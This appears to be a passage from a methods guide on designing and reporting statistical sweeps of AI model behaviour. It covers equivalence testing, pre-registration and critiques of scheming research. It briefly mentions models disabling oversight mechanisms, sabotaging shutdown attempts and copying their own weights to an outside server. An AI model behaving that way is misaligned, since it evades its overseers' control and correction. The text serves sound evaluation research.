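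More efficient methods make continuous checking practical for large comparisons. The method in *Rank Confidence Sequences* made errors in 1.6% of simulated runs in which results were checked 200 times. Using real results from 395 language models, it identified the top three with 6.2% of the trajectories needed for a full MMLU evaluation of every model. Most of the models were far from the top three, so their evaluations could stop early. When only the 20 best models were compared, it needed 31%. A sweep to find the few most sensitive models could save trajectories in the same way, but a sweep to estimate an average over all models could not.

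Early stopping also depends on the order of the runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes stopping once an estimate is precise enough, requires a random order so that early items don't differ systematically from later ones. Random order doesn't make related observations independent, so *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how AI models read price charts, applies its sequential test to scores from whole independent episodes.

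In the 16,000-trajectory plan, the researchers could therefore analyse the results after every 20 scenarios, four from each family, once every model has run them in both arms. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, they could stop at the second analysis only if the estimated effect were at least 3.4 points. If the true effect is two points, any sweep that stops there will overestimate it, so researchers who need an accurate estimate of the effect's size, as well as evidence that it exists, should collect the full sample.

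## Reporting results so that apparent effects are not over-read

Even a well-planned sweep can mislead if the report leaves out what readers need to judge it. If a report says only that three models were sensitive, readers can't tell whether the researchers ran three tests or three hundred, or whether the other models were unaffected or barely tested.

### What readers need

| What to report | Why it matters |
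|---|---|
| Every cell tested, including those with no apparent effect | The expected number of false positives depends on the number of tests |
| Trajectories and distinct scenarios in each cell | Runs of one scenario are correlated, so the number of trajectories alone overstates the information |
| The rate in each arm | Readers can work out percentage points or odds ratios, and see whether the baseline left room for a change |
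| Each effect with an interval, and the independent unit behind it | An interval across runs and an interval across scenarios support different claims |
| The test family, the correction and the raw p-values | Readers who would have chosen another family can apply their own correction |
| The minimum detectable effect | A missing effect means little if the design could not have detected it |
| Excluded and failed runs in each arm | Uneven losses can create or hide an effect |
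| The grader's model, prompt, threshold and error rates | The same trajectories can give very different rates under different graders |

Failed runs are easy to overlook. Suppose misbehaving takes more steps than behaving well, and half of the misbehaving runs in the changed-prompt arm hit a time limit. If the researchers drop those runs, the rate in that arm falls from 12% to 6.4%, and the prompt seems to reduce the behaviour. Reporting the number of failed runs in each arm lets readers calculate how much the missing runs could have changed the result.

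### One results paragraph, written twice

Suppose the original 20,000-trajectory sweep had four scenarios in each of the five families, and every model ran each scenario 25 times per arm. A weak report of the results might read:

> The changed prompt significantly increases misbehaviour in language models (10% to 12%, p < 0.001). The increase was significant in seven cells and largest for Model K, whose misbehaviour more than doubled (p = 0.009). Models C and M were robust.

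Every number here could be correct. But the first p-value treats all 20,000 trajectories as independent, and the paragraph doesn't mention that there were 100 cells. It presents Model K as a finding although the researchers picked it for having the largest rise, and it calls two models robust because their tests weren't significant. A better version would be:

> We tested 20 models in five scenario families, or 100 cells. Each family had four scenarios, which every model ran 25 times per arm. Our registered primary outcome was the average effect of the changed prompt. The behaviour occurred in 10.0% of control trajectories and 12.0% of changed-prompt trajectories, a rise of 2.0 points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5, with scenarios as the independent unit). The design had 80% power to detect an average effect of 3.6 points. Our tests of individual cells were exploratory. Seven had p-values below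 0.05, but none remained significant after a Holm correction for all 100. The largest rise was from 8% to 21%, for Model K in one family (uncorrected 95% interval for those four scenarios 3 to 23 points, adjusted p = 0.9). A single cell could reliably detect only a rise of about 15 points, so we can't say which models are sensitive or robust. We replaced 180 runs that crashed, 95 of them in the control arm. The appendix lists all 100 cells.

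The interval for the average assumes, as before, that the effect varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points. With that variation included, the data are compatible with no average effect in situations like these, so they no longer support the headline result. Model K's rise is also probably an overestimate (see "How many comparisons produce false and exaggerated findings").

### Error bars that don't say what they show

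AI developers often publish error bars that readers can't interpret. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at how several organisations display benchmark results. When they show error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error on either side of the score, which gives only about 68% confidence, and many aren't clearly labelled.

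One Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", doesn't give a confidence level. "Within problems" may also mean that the bars cover only the noise between repeated answers, not differences between problems. Scale AI calls the error bars on its leaderboard a "range". Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

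These are all capability scores, but the same labels would be at least as misleading for a rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 trajectories, an error bar of one standard error runs from 0% to 2%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

Readers also tend to check whether two bars overlap, which is unreliable with either kind of bar. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100 control trajectories and 17 of 100 with the changed prompt, the standard-error bars don't overlap, but the p-value is about 0.15. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so slightly overlapping intervals can still mean a significant difference. When both arms use the same scenarios, separate bars are even less informative because they don't show how much of the variation cancels out in the difference. An interval for the difference itself avoids these problems.

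### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

A non-significant result may be compatible with either a large effect or no effect. In the cell with 10 occurrences in one arm and 12 in the other, the interval ran from −7 to +11 points, so the result does not establish that the model is robust.

Post-hoc power, calculated from the observed effect, can't resolve the ambiguity. Its only input is the z-score, which already determines the p-value:

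```
observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)
```

A p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 25%, and a p-value of 0.65 gives 7%, regardless of how many trajectories the study had.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

To claim that a prompt makes no important difference, researchers have to test that claim directly. They start by choosing an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect they would still call negligible. The usual method is then the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. With a margin of two points, it works like this:

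1. Assume that the prompt lowers the rate by two points or more, and test whether the data contradict this at the 5% level.
2. Assume that the prompt raises the rate by two points or more, and test this at the 5% level too.
3. If the data contradict both assumptions, conclude that the effect is smaller than two points in either direction.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided with a 5% error rate. Running two tests needs no further correction, because both have to succeed.

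The sample size depends on the true effect. Suppose the behaviour has a rate of 10% in both arms. For 80% power, the two tests can fail 20% of the time between them, which allows 10% on each side and gives a multiplier of 1.28:

```
n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 3,850 trajectories per arm
```

This is almost the same as the 3,838 needed to detect a two-point rise, but it assumes that the prompt has no effect. If the prompt raises the rate by one point, which is still within the margin, the same sample has only about 41% power to show equivalence. A one-point margin would take about 15,400 trajectories per arm, even with no true effect.

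The running example has 100 trajectories per cell, but the test needs at least about 1,200 per arm when rates are near 10%. With fewer, the 90% interval is wider than the whole margin, so the test can't succeed whatever the observed gap.

These numbers assume independent trajectories. If effects vary by 5 points between scenarios, the researchers would need at least 54 scenarios to make a claim about similar situations in general, even with unlimited runs. The prompt could still have larger effects in particular scenarios.

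A result can be both statistically significant and negligible, or neither. The table shows four possible results with a two-point margin. It uses 95% intervals to judge both significance and negligibility, which is slightly stricter than TOST requires.

| 95% interval for the effect (points) | Evidence of an effect? | Evidence that it is below two points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
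| 0.3 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 to 3.9 | Yes | No |
| −7 to 11 | No | No |

The margin has to suit the behaviour. Three percentage points may be negligible for a decision that goes either way about half the time, but with that margin a dangerous behaviour could quadruple from 1% to 4% and still be reported as unchanged.

### A null result from 14,618 runs

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional appeals sway language models that are supposed to follow fixed rules. Eight models decided on grade appeals, loans and emergency medical priority in nine scenarios. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. The prompt adds either a vivid account of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length.

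Across 14,618 runs, the emotional version changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The interval lies inside the three-point margin, which Chun and Elkins justify by comparing it with tolerances in lending, medical triage and grading.

They also checked that the models could change their decisions when they should, because a model that always gave the same answer would otherwise look robust. When the facts changed, for example to a credit score of 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time. An instruction to approve regardless of the rules raised approvals by 47 to 70 points in seven of the eight models.

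The reported interval appears to treat runs as independent, although the paper's description of its method implies that the interval allows for correlation within each combination of scenario, condition and model. It extends 1.55 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is exactly what the formula for independent runs gives at the observed approval rate of 35.4%.

Allowing for differences between scenarios doesn't change the conclusion here. The paper lists an effect for each scenario, ranging from −3.1 to +0.4 points. Treating those nine effects as the data gives an average of −0.4 points, with an interval of about 0.9 points either side, which is still well inside the margin. This interval is narrower than the one that ignores scenarios because most scenarios produced nearly the same decisions in both arms. This is only a rough check, since nine scenarios are few for a t-interval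 and four of the effects are exactly zero.

The evidence for individual models and conditions is much weaker. Chun and Elkins calculate that the 20 runs in each condition could detect only a change of about 44 points or more. The intervals for single models are also inconsistent. One table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 an interval from −1.9 to +1.5, and another gives −4.5 to +3.7. Only the narrower one lies within the margin. It is almost as narrow as the interval for all eight models together, which is based on nearly eight times as many runs, so the two probably come from different methods.

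Failed runs make the result for Mistral-7B, the only model with a significant effect, less certain. Of 1,080 planned runs in each arm, 134 failed with the neutral passage and 71 with the emotional one. Chun and Elkins calculate that this imbalance could bias the estimate by up to 5.8 points, more than the 2.6-point effect, and they rightly call the effect suggestive.

The paper reports some of its follow-up experiments less carefully. In the hardest version of one, which removed the rules against considering personal stories and mixed the story in with the facts, approvals rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. The paper describes this result as within the three-point margin, but only the estimate is, because the interval extends above +3. The paper also says that eight of ten experiments fall entirely within the margin, but its summary table lists twelve experiments, and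 only three have 95% intervals entirely within it.

One inconclusive result came from a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Emotional appeals raised approvals by an estimated 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. For two of the models, the estimated increases were 50 and 37 points. Chun and Elkins treat this as a hypothesis for a new experiment because it was the largest of many comparisons. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that emotional appeals barely change the average decision when the rules give a clear answer.

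They also calculate a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The data were 18.7 times as likely under no effect as under their chosen range of plausible effects. But this factor is proportional to the width of that range. Across the widths they tried, it went from 6.2 to 62.5 on the same data, so anyone who reports a Bayes factor should also show how it changes with the prior.

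### Fixing the claim before seeing the data

Researchers could make almost any null result look like equivalence by choosing the margin afterwards. *Pre-registration* prevents this. Before collecting the data, or at least before looking at it, the researchers write down their plan in a document with a verifiable date. For a sweep, the plan should cover:

- the primary hypothesis and the test for it
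- the other tests, the test family and the correction
- any equivalence margin
- the grader and the threshold for counting a behaviour
- the rules for excluding runs and for stopping

The UK AI Security Institute registered the analysis for its 600,000-sample sweep. Researchers can still depart from a registered plan if they say so, because readers can then tell which analyses the data might have influenced. Registration doesn't fix a weak design, such as a test with only three scenarios.

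*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows how detailed a plan can be. They asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates across nine evaluations. For comparison, they asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general, to test whether a model's predictions about itself contain information specific to that model.

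They set an equivalence margin of 0.05 in correlation, one fifth of the score of the best method that relied on asking the model. They chose it using development data, before scoring any predictions on the test data. They also fixed in advance which conclusion each possible interval would support:

| Position of the 95% interval | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | The two are equivalent |
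| Upper end below +0.05 | Any advantage is smaller than 0.05 |
| Includes zero, with the upper end at or above +0.05 | No detectable difference, but no bound within the margin |

Two further levels covered small and substantial advantages. In the registered comparison, asking a model about itself changed the correlation by −0.03 compared with asking it about AI agents in general, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.04. This result supports the second conclusion but not the first, because asking a model about itself could still be noticeably worse.

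Blandfort and Pawar tested whether frontier models describe themselves more accurately than smaller ones. The difference was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. They had predicted a stronger conclusion in their plan, but they reported only a null result and said it wasn't evidence of equivalence.

They also state that, with six models in each tier, they expected intervals to extend about 0.04 either side of the estimate, which would make any tighter margin untestable. The interval for the frontier comparison actually extends almost 0.15 either side, so no result with that precision could have shown equivalence within 0.05. The six frontier entries are also only three models, each run with reasoning on and off, and the two versions of each model probably behave alike.

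### Held-out scenarios and honest labels

Testing on fresh scenarios provides a check that registration alone can't. Researchers can explore one set of scenarios freely if they keep another untouched for a final test. The held-out set should contain different situations, not new runs or light rewordings of the old ones. Blandfort and Pawar held out whole school subjects and task categories, and in one evaluation the entire domain of cyber security.

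Nine of the 13 registered predictions held as stated, one held partly and three failed. In two evaluations, models appeared to have specific self-knowledge on the development data, with advantages of 0.21 and 0.17, but these became −0.11 and +0.03 on the held-out data. Showing the real test questions to a model that was generating practice scenarios improved predictions by 0.22 on the development data, but the difference was −0.01 on the held-out data. Without a held-out set, both patterns would have looked like plausible findings.

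A result is *confirmatory* if the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the test before seeing the data, and *exploratory* otherwise. The label belongs next to each result, including in the abstract. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. They added this analysis after seeing the test results and label it descriptive, even though the interval for the difference is far from zero.

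### Lessons from talking apes

Some critics think research on misaligned AI has deeper problems than missing intervals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and say they want stronger evidence because they take the risks seriously.

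In the most famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas. But a striking pair of signs is weak evidence unless someone also counts the pairs that made no sense.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was raising a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. He may simply have learned to keep signing until the food arrived. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

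Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar weaknesses: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses language that assumes human-like motives. They quote a well-known paper's claim that five models "readily engage in such behaviours". "Readily" implies a rate, but a reader can't tell from that sentence whether it means 2% of runs or 80%.

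Several experiments tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then reveal that its developers want something else. If the model disables an oversight mechanism, it may be scheming or following an unusually forceful instruction. Distinguishing these explanations would take other experimental conditions, such as a milder instruction or one that doesn't conflict with what the developers want, rather than more runs of the same prompt.

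### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, make a similar argument and turn it into practical advice. They distinguish three levels of evidence according to what a study claims:

| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L1, behavioural | The model does this at a certain rate, in this setting and with this grader | A measurable definition and a described evaluation |
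| L2, functional | The behaviour causes harm in realistic use | A consistent effect across reasonable variations, usually with human participants if the harm is to people |
| L3, causal-mechanistic | The behaviour happens for this reason | Interventions, and tests of other explanations |

A study doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. A sweep with randomly assigned arms can give L3 evidence that a threat in the prompt changes a model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model wants to survive, which is a different causal claim. Gupta and colleagues say that papers often use the language of motives when they have only L1 evidence.

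They showed how fragile some L1 results are by regrading the same model responses with different judge models and different rules for scores that fell exactly on the threshold. The share of responses counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading. This 9.2-point spread is much larger than the two-point effect in the running example, and collecting more trajectories would not reduce it.

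In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it misbehave more broadly. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still marked 5.88% of its coherent responses as misaligned. A study that assumes a baseline rate of zero would therefore attribute to the bad habit some misbehaviour that unusual but harmless training can also produce.

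Their checklist follows a study from its definitions to its conclusions. Among other things, it asks researchers to:

- define the behaviour in measurable terms and list other explanations for it
- report the numbers of test items and independent trials, and justify them for the claim
- include examples that look like the behaviour but aren't
- give the judge's version, prompt and settings, and compare it with human labels
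- report base rates, effect sizes and intervals
- state what the evidence does not establish

A report on a large sweep also needs to state the number of comparisons, the correction for them and the minimum detectable effect, none of which are on the checklist. Some of the checklist's items may be excessive for a quick exploratory study, and Gupta and colleagues say that researchers should adapt the list to their claims.

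### When a demonstration is enough

One reply to these critics is that a developer doesn't need to know the precise rate of a dangerous behaviour before acting on it. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server even once, its developer should investigate immediately, not wait for 3,838 trajectories per arm. Demanding more evidence can also become an excuse for delay, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. They also accept that L1 evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and safeguards such as incident reporting.

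The reply is right about claims that a model *can* do something, but a person still has to read the flagged transcript to check that it isn't one of the grader's false alarms. The setup matters too. One study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a later investigation attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

The report should also state the number of attempts. A behaviour that appeared in the first ordinary run calls for a different response from one that appeared after 10,000 runs of a scenario adjusted to provoke it, although both show that the behaviour is possible.

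The reply does not support claims that a model *tends* to misbehave, that one model is worse than another, or that a threat makes misbehaviour more likely. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1 of 30 runs and model B in none. The case in model A may be alarming enough to delay its release. But model B's true rate could be as high as 9.5%, so these results are no reason to think that model B is safer.
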